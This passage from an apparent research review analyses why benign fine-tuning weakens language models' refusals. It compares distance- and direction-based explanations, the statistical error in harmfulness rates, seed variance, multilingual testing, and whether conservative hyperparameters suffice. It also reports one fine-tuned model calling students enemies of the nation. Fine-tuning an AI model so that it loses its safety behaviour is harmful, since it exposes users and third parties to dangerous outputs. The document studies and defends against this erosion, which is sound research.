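Even a strong penalty could shorten the wrong part of the update. Suppose the task loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature $a$, and its lowest point is at distance $x^*$ from the original weights. With the penalty, training settles at

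$$x = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,x^*$$

The model still moves 90% of the way if $a$ is nine times $\lambda$, but only 10% if $a$ is one-ninth of $\lambda$. The penalty therefore mostly removes movement that has little effect on the fine-tuning loss. It leaves most of the movement that strongly reduces that loss, even when that movement damages refusals.

The A-GEM result supports this third explanation. A-GEM limits direction, using a store of safety examples. At each step it compares the task gradient $g$ with the gradient $s$ that would improve the safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

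$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g^\top s}{s^\top s}\,s \qquad \text{when } g^\top s < 0$$

A-GEM's projection barely shortens the gradient unless the conflict is strong. With a cosine of −0.1 between $g$ and $s$, the length falls by only 0.5%. Both methods scored 3.81 on MT-Bench after training on Dolly, but the ASR was 0.58% with A-GEM and 14.42% with the L2 penalty. On Alpaca, the two methods also had nearly equal utility and very different ASRs.

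A-GEM had the advantage of using safety data, which the L2 penalty did not. It also made the Dolly model more reluctant to answer harmless WildJailbreak prompts, lowering its score on them from 80.5 to 67.6. Still, the comparison is hard to explain by distance from the original weights alone.

### What the moving average did

The moving average gave the best results without safety data, so it looks like strong support for staying close to the original. Kim and colleagues define it as

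$$\bar{\theta}_t = \beta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the trained weights after $t$ updates and $\bar{\theta}_t$ is the average. (They write $\eta$ for $\beta$, but $\eta$ is the learning rate elsewhere here.) The 2.70% comes from $\beta = 0.25$ according to their results table, although their description of the main settings gives 0.1.

In their description, training continues on $\theta_t$ while the average runs alongside it. At $\beta = 0.25$ this gives

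$$\bar{\theta}_t = 0.75\,\theta_t + 0.1875\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.047\,\theta_{t-2} + \dots$$

This average covers little more than one step of training. After ten updates, the original model's share of it is $0.25^{10}$, or less than one part in a million. The averaged model is nearly identical to the latest trained one, so it should be about as unsafe.

Alternatively, they may have fed the average back into training, so that each update started from it. If $u_t$ is the update, then $\theta_t = \bar{\theta}_{t-1} + u_t$, and substituting this into the definition gives

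$$\bar{\theta}_t = \bar{\theta}_{t-1} + 0.75\,u_t$$

Apart from small changes in later gradients, this is the same as lowering the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $1.5\times10^{-5}$. That might help somewhat, but it is unlikely to beat the full search, which included a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and much larger batches and reached only 4.62%.

Another of their experiments fits neither version. When they updated the average every 5 or 10 steps instead of every step, the ASR rose from 2.70% to 12.12% and 12.69%. If they fed the average back into training, the weight change from each block of steps would still shrink by 25%, so the update frequency should hardly matter. If they kept the average separate, less frequent updates would give older weights more influence, which should make the model slightly safer.

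A third possibility is that they blended in the original weights at every step. The distance $x$ from the original would then follow $x_t = 0.75(x_{t-1} + u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the movement at step $t$, and could never exceed three steps' worth of movement, however long the training. Blending every 5 or 10 steps would raise that limit to 15 or 30 steps' worth, which fits the pattern in the ASRs. The utility scores fit this explanation less well, because at $\beta = 0.4$ the model could move only 1.5 steps' worth from the original, yet its MT-Bench score was 3.29, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

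The paper's appendix doesn't make clear which method was used. The result is probably not a fluke, because the same method cut the AdvBench ASR from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 1.5% for Phi-3. But the result supports the distance explanation only if the method kept the models much closer to their original weights than the published formula would.

Under either of the first two versions, setting $\beta = 0.01$ changes almost nothing, yet the run with this setting had an ASR of 10.19% instead of 15.96%. If one of those versions is right, two nearly identical runs differed by 30 answers out of 520, and the improvement from gradient clipping, to 9.62%, could also be chance.

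### A basin that is narrow in some directions

The main rival explanation is that direction matters more than distance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the region of safe weights as a "narrow safety basin". They subtracted the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned chat version and called the difference the alignment direction. They also fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples to get a harmful direction. Then they measured how far each model could move along either one before losing its safety, in relative units:

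| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

How far the weights can move before a model loses its safety behaviour clearly depends on the direction. However, the comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers found the harmful direction by making a model harmful. The table shows that a dangerous direction exists, but not that fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data moves a model along it.

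Yang and colleagues also report that harmful directions are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006 against 0.0085 for random directions. This is puzzling, because random directions in a large space are already almost perpendicular. By a formula that Peng and colleagues give, the typical cosine in a space of $n$ dimensions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

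For one 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is about 0.0002. The harmful directions were therefore no closer to perpendicular than random directions would be, unless the comparison used much smaller matrices.

Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to LoRA training on the part of the update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C^{\perp}\Delta W\rVert^2$$

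Here $\Delta W$ is the update and $C^{\perp}$ removes its component along the alignment direction. In one test, Llama-2 was trained on news classification with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Averaged over five dataset sizes, the share of harmful answers was 14.8% with ordinary training and 3.2% with AsFT, at about the same task accuracy. On 1,000 purely harmless examples, ordinary training led to only 2.4% harmful answers, so AsFT had little harm to prevent.

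Whether the benefit comes from direction is less clear. If the alignment direction is a single direction among millions, almost all of any update is perpendicular to it, and AsFT is close to an ordinary penalty on distance. (If $C^\perp$ instead removes everything in the column space of the weight difference, the penalty is zero whenever that difference is a square matrix of full rank, so this can't be exactly what Yang and colleagues ran.) They also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction and found no benefit. That result is also consistent with the distance explanation, because such a penalty leaves most of the movement untouched. They didn't compare AsFT with a plain L2 penalty of the same strength.

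Better evidence comes from a variant that uses harmful data to find harmful directions and steers training away from them. With this variant, an average of 9.0% of answers were harmful, so it achieved about half of the full method's improvement while restricting less of the update.

Yang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether the basin's width along random directions predicts risk. Peng and colleagues scored each model by its average safety within the basin. With Llama-2's system prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 90.4 and Llama-2-7B scored 85.3. With no system prompt, the two were almost equal. Yet after Yang and colleagues trained both on the same contaminated news data with the same settings, 73.6% of Llama-3's answers were harmful, compared with 17.6% of Llama-2's.

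### Doubts about a separate safety subspace

If the direction of the weight change matters, it might be possible to find the directions that encode safety and prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They took the strongest directions in the difference between base and aligned weights as a candidate safety subspace. In a separate version of the test, they used models they had trained specifically for safety.

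They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two with 20% harmful data. After training, they split each update into the parts inside and outside the subspace.

Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the subspace than useful ones. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace made useful updates more useful and harmful updates more harmful than keeping an equally large random part. When the researchers removed the subspace from the mixed update, both accuracy and harm fell. They conclude that constraining updates in this way "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature".

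They also compared the strongest directions of different weight updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should use similar directions, since both change safety. Instead, harmful training and mathematics training overlapped the most.

This counts against a neat separation between safety and everything else, but distance still doesn't fully explain the effects. Any movement in the directions they found has large effects, so two updates of equal length can still change behaviour by very different amounts.

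Other results suggest that safety and task learning can be partly separated. Hsu and colleagues projected the updates in a few matrices and removed most of the safety loss without making Llama-2 worse at summarising. When models were fine-tuned on GSM8K mixed with harmful data, AsFT reduced harmful answers from 56.0% to 14.4%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 23.8% to 26.0%.

Some of the conflict may come from when each method is applied. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered updates after training had already tied useful and harmful changes together. A penalty applied during training can lead the model to learn the task in a different way. Being unable to cleanly separate the changes after training therefore doesn't rule out reaching the same accuracy more safely.

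### Combining distance and direction

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a formula that includes both ideas. They measure safety loss as the fall in the log-probability that the model assigns to safe answers. For a small update $\Delta$, and assuming that the original model is already ideal on those answers,

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta$$

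$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's probabilities on safety prompts. If its principal directions have curvatures $\lambda_i$ and the update makes an angle $\phi_i$ with each of them, the formula becomes

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \lambda_i \cos^2\phi_i$$

The damage from an update is proportional to its squared length and also depends on its direction. Doubling the length quadruples the damage, while turning the update towards a sensitive direction can multiply the damage by far more. Suppose one direction in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 and the others have none. A random update puts on average one ten-thousandth of its squared length in that direction. An update of the same length that puts 10% of its squared length there does 1,000 times as much damage.

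This explains how five small updates on harmful examples could do as much damage as far larger random noise. It also fits the merging test, where halving the distance along a fixed path should cut the loss to a quarter. ASR needn't follow the same curve, because an answer flips only when compliance becomes more likely than refusal. The basin can therefore have a sharp edge even if the probability of refusal falls smoothly.

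Springer and colleagues used the formula to compare seven training datasets on two small models. For full-parameter fine-tuning, the score mostly separated dangerous datasets from safe ones, although it missed 100 Alpaca examples chosen to be risky. For LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because they didn't divide by the squared length of each update, even the full-parameter result can't show how much of the difference came from the update's direction.

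Wang and colleagues tested direction more cleanly, because their risk score scales each module's update to the same length before comparing it with a danger direction and a safety direction. Without the scaling, length also affected the score, which then ranked the data poorly. The Dolly set it marked as riskiest produced an ASR of only 13.1%, compared with 71.3% for the full method. They attribute this to short answers, which produce large gradients without always doing more damage.

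*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) provides a similar contrast, using LoRA runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same starting point, random seed and number of updates (250). The training data paired harmless answers with instructions rewritten so that the original model would refuse them more often. Safety loss was greater where refusals had been more common. Training on the original instructions caused no safety loss, with a harm score of 1.01 before and 1.00 after. Although the rewriting was deliberate, the result shows how training on a harmless answer can directly counteract a model's tendency to refuse.

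Guo and colleagues add that the location of the change matters. They estimated the Fisher matrix on safety examples before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer's feed-forward output, the greatest curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety but only 1.2 for science questions. They argue that small changes there can switch the model from refusing to complying while leaving its knowledge largely intact.

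Lost refusals may themselves cause part of that rise in curvature. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it grows as refusal becomes less likely. Measured curvature would therefore rise even if something else had made the model refuse less. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour in the model but shifts it to less influential regions of the weights.

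### Which results each view explains

Distance from the original weights is the natural explanation for the result of the merging test and for much of the learning rate's effect. It can't explain why Llama-2 stayed safe through more than 3,000 updates per epoch on ORCA. It also fits poorly with Mou and colleagues' safety training, where LoRA made larger changes than full-parameter training in most layers but damaged other abilities less.

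Direction explains those results better, along with the gap between A-GEM and the L2 penalty, but it can't by itself explain why the same data do less harm at a lower learning rate. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate greatly reduced the harm from the riskiest examples but left the risk ranking unchanged. The combined formula predicts this if the data mostly determine direction and the learning rate mostly determines distance. It also explains why the learning rate acts as a moderator, because shortening an update hardly matters unless its direction is dangerous, in which case it matters a great deal.

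The combination may also explain why raising the learning rate did more harm in the Alpaca grid than adding updates. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples and measured how far it moved along a danger direction. With about 17 times as many examples, and so as many more updates, the movement grew only from about 8 to 12. That is roughly proportional to the number of updates raised to the power 0.14, and the power had to be below 0.44 to order the grid correctly. The match is only suggestive, because these runs used LoRA and added updates by training on new examples at a fixed batch size, while the grid added updates by making batches smaller.

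The model moved only slightly further over that range, but its safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. In a single run on Dolly, most of the safety loss also came late, after movement along the danger direction had slowed. Both results fit a basin with a steep edge. But Wang and colleagues took their danger directions from models trained to answer harmful questions, and such training may also make models more likely to answer questions in general. Measuring movement along the update from training on unrelated harmless data would show how much of the drift is specific to danger.

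Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm fell after the second epoch while task accuracy kept rising. Neither distance nor direction yet explains this late recovery. The models might have moved back towards their original weights, or later updates might have cancelled the damaging part of earlier ones while the total distance grew. Measuring how far the weights have moved from their original values after each epoch, and how that change affects refusals, would distinguish these possibilities.

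## How firm the comparisons are

The effect of learning rate on Alpaca is too large to be due to chance. The evidence for batch size is weaker, and several reported differences between numbers of epochs or types of adapter are no larger than the noise in the tests.

### Error from the choice of prompts

A harmfulness rate measured on 330 prompts is only an estimate, because a different set of harmful requests would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error is the typical size of that kind of error. For the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, it is

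$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In Qi and colleagues' Alpaca grid, cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 at the lower learning rate raised the harmfulness rate from 16.1% to 23.6%. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.161 \times 0.839 + 0.236 \times 0.764}{330}} \approx 0.031$$

The difference of 7.5 percentage points is therefore about 2.4 standard errors. Researchers usually treat anything above about two as unlikely to be due to chance. Llama-2's rate fell from 16.7% to 13.0% between three and five epochs, a drop of only 1.3 standard errors. A difference that large would appear nearly one time in five even if the extra epochs had no effect.

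This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same 330 prompts. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, so two related models tend to fail on the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. If $b$ prompts get a harmful answer only from the first model and $c$ only from the second, the standard error becomes

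$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The two batch-size runs produced 53 and 78 fully harmful answers. The difference would be 3.6 standard errors if 40 prompts drew a fully harmful answer in both runs, and 5.2 if all 53 prompts from the first run also did so in the second. Accounting for overlap in the same way could raise the epoch comparison from 1.3 standard errors to as much as 3.5. Qi and colleagues report only totals, so nobody can work out the actual overlap without their individual answers.

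Other features of a test make the error larger. The 330 prompts come in 11 categories of 30, and Qi and colleagues found that requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable after benign fine-tuning. If a setting mainly affects a few categories, the 330 prompts provide less information about other kinds of harm than the formula implies. Sampling several answers to each prompt doesn't increase the number of prompts. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for this can be more than three times those usually reported.

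Results from small test sets are much less precise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) calculates that a 50% refusal rate on ten prompts is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. With 30 prompts, as in Guan and colleagues' test of answer length, the range is still about 33% to 67%.

### The same training, repeated five times

Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter, so two runs with otherwise identical settings produce different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters.

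They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size (14,624 examples). Every run used LoRA with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, and lasted five epochs. They saved the model after each epoch and repeated each run with five seeds. They then used SORRY-Bench's 440 requests and its judge model to measure how often each model complied.

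Fine-tuning clearly raised compliance in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 answers with the same data and settings.

Part of that spread came from randomness in how the models chose their words. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses its most likely next word, while at 0.7 it sometimes chooses others. The 73% and 82% come from tests at 0.7, so they reflect randomness in both training and word choice. When the researchers tested individual models five times each at 0.7, the scores varied between tests, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked twice to insult Asian students, rebuked the user the first time and called the students enemies of the nation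 the second time.

The higher temperature also raised average compliance for the Llama models, though the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who trained with only one seed could have concluded the opposite. It made no visible difference for Mistral. A developer whose product samples at 0.7 could therefore underestimate compliance by testing at 0.

With more epochs, compliance rose or stayed at its already raised level in all four combinations of model and dataset. A later study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, which shared three authors with the first, found that harm usually fell after the second epoch. It used ten times the learning rate and mainly measured harmfulness instead of compliance. Both studies found an overall rise in the compliance of Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, where they are most alike.

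Fraser and colleagues then kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama itself. Training on these answers reduced safety far less. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one epoch, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe than before fine-tuning. The settings and number of updates were the same, so whether LoRA training causes a large safety loss depends on what the answers contain.

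The experiment doesn't hold the movement of the weights constant, however. For answers $y$ sampled directly from the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$, the average gradient is zero at the start of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

When a model is fine-tuned on answers it wrote itself, individual gradients change the weights, but they have no shared direction, so the changes mostly cancel. Sampling the answers at a low temperature would leave some shared direction. Training on self-written answers may be safer because of their content, because the weights move less, or both.

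Compliance is also a crude measure of harm. For hate speech requests, the researchers scored the toxicity of the answers with Perspective API, a Google moderation tool. Training on Dolly made Mistral's compliant answers more toxic on average, with some extreme cases. Llama complied more often as training went on, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less.

The absolute rates call for some caution because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models' refusals were already weak before fine-tuning, and the spread between seeds might differ in a model with proper safety training.

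When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the models instead became safer on average, though results differed widely between seeds. According to the training log, OpenAI checked each model against its usage policies before making it available, and the researchers suspect that it had added other safeguards. Results from a hosted service may therefore reflect the provider's precautions as much as the training settings.

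### Which differences survive

A rough estimate of how much results vary between runs makes it possible to recheck the main comparisons. The gap between the highest and lowest of five runs is typically about 2.3 standard deviations, so Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, provide a second estimate. They gave the same safety training to 150 one-billion-parameter models, built from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs each, and used two seeds for the safety training. A single model's rate of answering jailbreak prompts typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for its pretraining dataset. The safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance between models and the pretraining run for 32%. If the same proportions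 apply to the 3.44 points, the seed alone contributes about

$$3.44 \times \sqrt{\frac{19}{19+32}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

A value of 3 points lies between the two estimates. It also fits Cao and colleagues' finding that changing the seed typically moved compliance by 5 points. If $\sigma$ is this standard deviation, the error in a comparison of two single runs is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

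This figure is cautious because it counts some of the randomness in individual answers twice. The table gives each difference in standard errors, first allowing only for the choice of prompts and then also for variation between runs. The first seven rows come from Qi and colleagues and the last two from Kim and colleagues, who used 520 prompts. The first row includes variation for only one run because the original model involves no new training.

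| Comparison | Rates | Prompts only | Prompts and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 before and after Alpaca | 0.3%, 16.1% | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, batch size 128 | 16.1%, 34.2% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Batch size 128 and 16, lower learning rate | 16.1%, 23.6% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Batch size 128 and 16, higher learning rate | 34.2%, 46.4% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 and 5 epochs, Llama-2 | 16.7%, 13.0% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
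| 1 and 5 epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.8%, 23.0% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Full-parameter and LoRA, batch size 16 | 23.6%, 25.2% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Default and best tuned, Dolly | 15.96%, 4.62% | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Without and with gradient clipping, Dolly | 15.96%, 9.62% | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The learning rate effect is secure, especially since it appears at all four batch sizes. Averaging the two batch-size rows gives a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, so smaller batches probably do more harm, but how much more is uncertain. Neither epoch comparison is convincing by itself. A small difference doesn't prove that two settings are equally safe. This test could miss a difference of several points, in either direction, between full-parameter training and LoRA.

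Kim and colleagues' improvement also comes partly from choosing the best run. If ten settings were equally safe and their scores varied by 3 points through chance alone, the best would look about 4.6 points safer than the average. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the measured fall was much larger, at 11.3 points, and tuned settings also helped on Alpaca. But a new run at the same settings would probably score somewhat worse than 4.62%.

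### The same model tested in two languages

Repeating a run can't correct for a test that misses some of the loss of safety behaviour. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* shows how much the conclusion can depend on the language of the test. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless Dolly-style training examples and translate them into eight other languages. They trained six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families on each version, using LoRA, a constant learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and three seeds.

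They tested every model with SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers checked the translated requests, and a translation model put the answers into English for the judge.

Gemma-3-4B barely changed on the English test after training in English, and training in other languages generally made it safer on that test. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model did, an increase that a developer testing only in English would have missed.

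The researchers also varied LoRA's scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, using 8 in the main runs and 2 for comparison. The table gives compliance rates after one epoch, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and training language | English test: original | $\alpha/r=2$ | $\alpha/r=8$ | Same-language test: original | $\alpha/r=2$ | $\alpha/r=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
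| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

For Gemma trained in Hindi, the stronger scaling raised compliance by 32 points on the English test but made almost no difference on the Hindi test. The same change made Llama trained in Hindi more compliant in English and less compliant in Hindi. Whether the scaling factor affects compliance, and in which direction, therefore depends on the test language.

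Low compliance doesn't always mean a model is safe. Qwen3-0.6B also became less willing to answer harmless requests, so the researchers suspect it was losing ability. They found no consistent relationship between changes in compliance and scores on a short version of the MMLU exam. Translation also adds error. Reviewers judged at least 91% of the back-translated answers accurate in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog.

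Training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed the English results much, but same-language compliance sometimes fell, especially for Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suspect that these drops also reflect lost ability. In a limited set of five-epoch runs, compliance often fell to zero, probably because the models had stopped producing usable answers.

### What a sound comparison needs

To show that one setting is safer than another, an experiment needs repeated runs, equal utility, an equal number of updates where epochs or batch size vary, a check that the answers are coherent, and a report of any runs that failed. None of the main studies meets all five requirements.

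| Requirement | Studies that meet it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Fraser and colleagues used five seeds; Taraghi and colleagues, Cao and colleagues and the multilingual study used three | Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues give one figure per setting |
| Equal utility | None fully | Kim and colleagues plot safety against MT-Bench; Vishnubhotla and colleagues select models by task accuracy |
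| Equal updates | Cao and colleagues, and Fraser and colleagues when comparing datasets | Qi, Kim, Guan and their colleagues let updates vary with batch size |
| Coherent answers | Vishnubhotla and colleagues and the multilingual study | Qi and colleagues read sample answers but did not check each setting separately |
| Failed runs reported | Taraghi and colleagues and the multilingual study | Taraghi and colleagues left failed runs out of their main averages |

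Repeated runs need different seeds to show how much results vary by chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues plot a range around each result, but it covers four versions of LoRA, so it reflects differences between adapters as well as chance. More seeds can't make up for too few prompts. With five runs per setting, the error in the first batch-size comparison would fall from about 5.3 to 3.6 points, and most of the remaining error would come from the choice of prompts.

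Vishnubhotla and colleagues' comparison of Safe LoRA with ordinary LoRA shows why methods should be compared at equal utility. On GSM8K, ordinary LoRA gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmfulness rate of 6.9%. The safest version of Safe LoRA reduced harmfulness to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy to 49.7%. The most accurate version had 3.2% harmfulness and 67.8% accuracy, so it kept most of the safety gain while nearly matching ordinary LoRA's accuracy.

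Equalising the number of updates is harder when batch sizes differ, because the run with the larger batch then trains on more examples. The best solution is to make the comparison twice, once with equal updates and once with equal examples. If the larger batch is safer both times, neither extra updates nor extra data can explain the result.

Incoherent answers can raise or lower harm scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, found that their judge marked single letters as unsafe. Studies should also count failed runs separately, because leaving them out can hide part of a setting's effect. Taraghi and colleagues left 29 models from failed runs out of their main analysis.

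## Whether conservative settings are adequate advice for developers acting in good faith

Conservative settings are a good starting point, but recommending them is not adequate advice by itself. They usually reduce the loss of safety behaviour without eliminating it, and a developer can't know which settings are conservative enough without testing the model on harmful requests.

### The advice and the case for it

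The advice is to use a lower learning rate and a larger batch (through gradient accumulation if memory is short), and perhaps to train a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 against "reckless fine-tuning with improper hyperparameters", meaning higher learning rates and smaller batches than the official recipe. Kim and colleagues go further, arguing that developers can largely avoid safety problems "without specialized interventions". Taraghi and colleagues found no clear effect of learning rate. They advise developers to start from a model with good safety training, prefer LoRA or IA3 to prompt-based methods, and check each category of harm separately.

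The strongest point in favour of conservative settings is that they are easy to adopt. A developer can lower the learning rate with one edit to a configuration file, and needs no new training software or safety examples, which a small company may not have.

Tuning the training settings can also work as well as a simple method that needs safety examples. Kim and colleagues compared their best-tuned settings, which used no safety data, with training that mixed in examples from a public safety dataset. On Dolly, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.62% with the tuned settings and 4.81% with the safety examples. On Alpaca, the rates were 8.08% and 9.81%. Neither approach scored consistently higher on MT-Bench.

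Gentler training takes longer if the developer adds epochs to make up for slower learning, as Kim and colleagues did. One epoch on Dolly took them about 45 minutes on two workstation GPUs, so five epochs would take nearly four hours, which most developers could manage.

### Results on three models

The fullest test of tuned settings covers three models that Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly. The table also includes A-GEM, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with stored safety examples. Lower is better in the first three result columns, but higher is better in the last, where a model loses points for refusing legitimate requests.

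| Model | Training | AdvBench | SafetyInstruct | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Default | 15.96% | 8.6% | 57.50% | 80.48% |
| Llama-2-7B | Best tuned | 4.62% | 5.0% | 48.85% | 74.76% |
| Llama-2-7B | A-GEM | 0.58% | 5.2% | 43.90% | 67.62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Default | 63.46% | 30.6% | 83.10% | 88.57% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Best tuned | 13.27% | 6.2% | 66.70% | 80.00% |
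| Qwen2.5-3B | A-GEM | 2.50% | 2.0% | 54.45% | 78.57% |
| Phi-3 | Default | 49.04% | 14.9% | 79.95% | 82.86% |
| Phi-3 | Best tuned | 18.27% | 2.0% | 65.65% | 77.62% |
| Phi-3 | A-GEM | 4.62% | 1.1% | 49.45% | 76.67% |

Tuning the training settings cut compliance by 63% to 79% on AdvBench, which states its requests plainly, but cut unsafe answers by only 15% to 20% on WildJailbreak, which disguises them. Part of this difference may come from how the models behaved before fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues give no scores for the original models, and even before fine-tuning a chat model can answer many disguised requests unsafely. Some of the 48.85% unsafe-answer rate that remained for Llama-2 may therefore not be due to fine-tuning.

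Scores on harmless prompts fell for all three models. The scores correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which implies drops of 12, 18 and 11 prompts. The Llama-2 drop alone could be chance, but the combined drop is about three standard errors, counting only error from the choice of prompts. Tuned models are probably more reluctant to answer legitimate requests than models trained at the default settings.

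For Qwen and Phi, training with safety examples reduced unsafe answers much more than tuning the training settings did, and made the models only slightly more reluctant to answer harmless prompts. With A-GEM, which uses safety examples, Qwen gave three fewer acceptable answers to harmless prompts than with tuned settings, but its rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was 12 percentage points lower. A-GEM also made Llama-2 safer on AdvBench than tuning did, but more reluctant to answer harmless prompts.

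### Choosing the settings takes a safety test

Kim and colleagues don't state how they picked the best-tuned models, but they almost certainly looked at safety scores. Their sweeps plot ASR beside utility for every setting, and the 4.62% they report for the sweeps is also the result for the best-tuned model. On Alpaca, the tuned model scored lower on MT-Bench than the default one, so they would not have chosen it on utility alone.

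The paper mentions no separate prompts for choosing the settings, so the AdvBench figures may overstate how well the chosen settings work. But the rate of harmful answers also fell on SafetyInstruct, from 30.6% to 6.2% for Qwen and from 14.9% to 2.0% for Phi.

If developers have to compare safety scores to find good settings, they still need the testing that the advice seemed to make unnecessary. Kim and colleagues, who call the search "cost-inefficient", don't list the values that worked best, so developers can't simply copy them. Trying every combination of their three learning rates, three batch sizes and four gradient accumulation settings on Llama-2 would take 36 runs, or about 27 hours at one epoch each.

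A developer can still follow a weaker version of the advice without any test, by using a somewhat lower learning rate and a somewhat larger batch size than usual. The experiments support changing the settings in these directions, but they don't show by how much.

### Recommended settings can already do damage

Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for their main Llama-2 runs on Alpaca and Dolly, and safety still eroded. They also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it at those settings on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images, and its rate of fully harmful answers rose from 0% to 18.8%. A developer who followed the official recommendations would have had no reason to think these settings reckless.

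The official learning rate may still have been too high, since Qi and colleagues tested none lower. But in that case, being conservative would no longer mean following the recommended settings, and developers would have to search for a safe rate themselves.

Using LoRA at a modest learning rate does not guarantee that a model keeps its safety behaviour either. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with rank-8 LoRA, a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $\alpha/r$ of only 0.5. After three epochs on 5,000 GSM8K problems, the model's average ASR on three sets of harmful prompts was 66.0%. With the same settings and number of updates on SST-2, where the task is to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, the average was 6.2%. A developer could not have told from the settings which job was dangerous.

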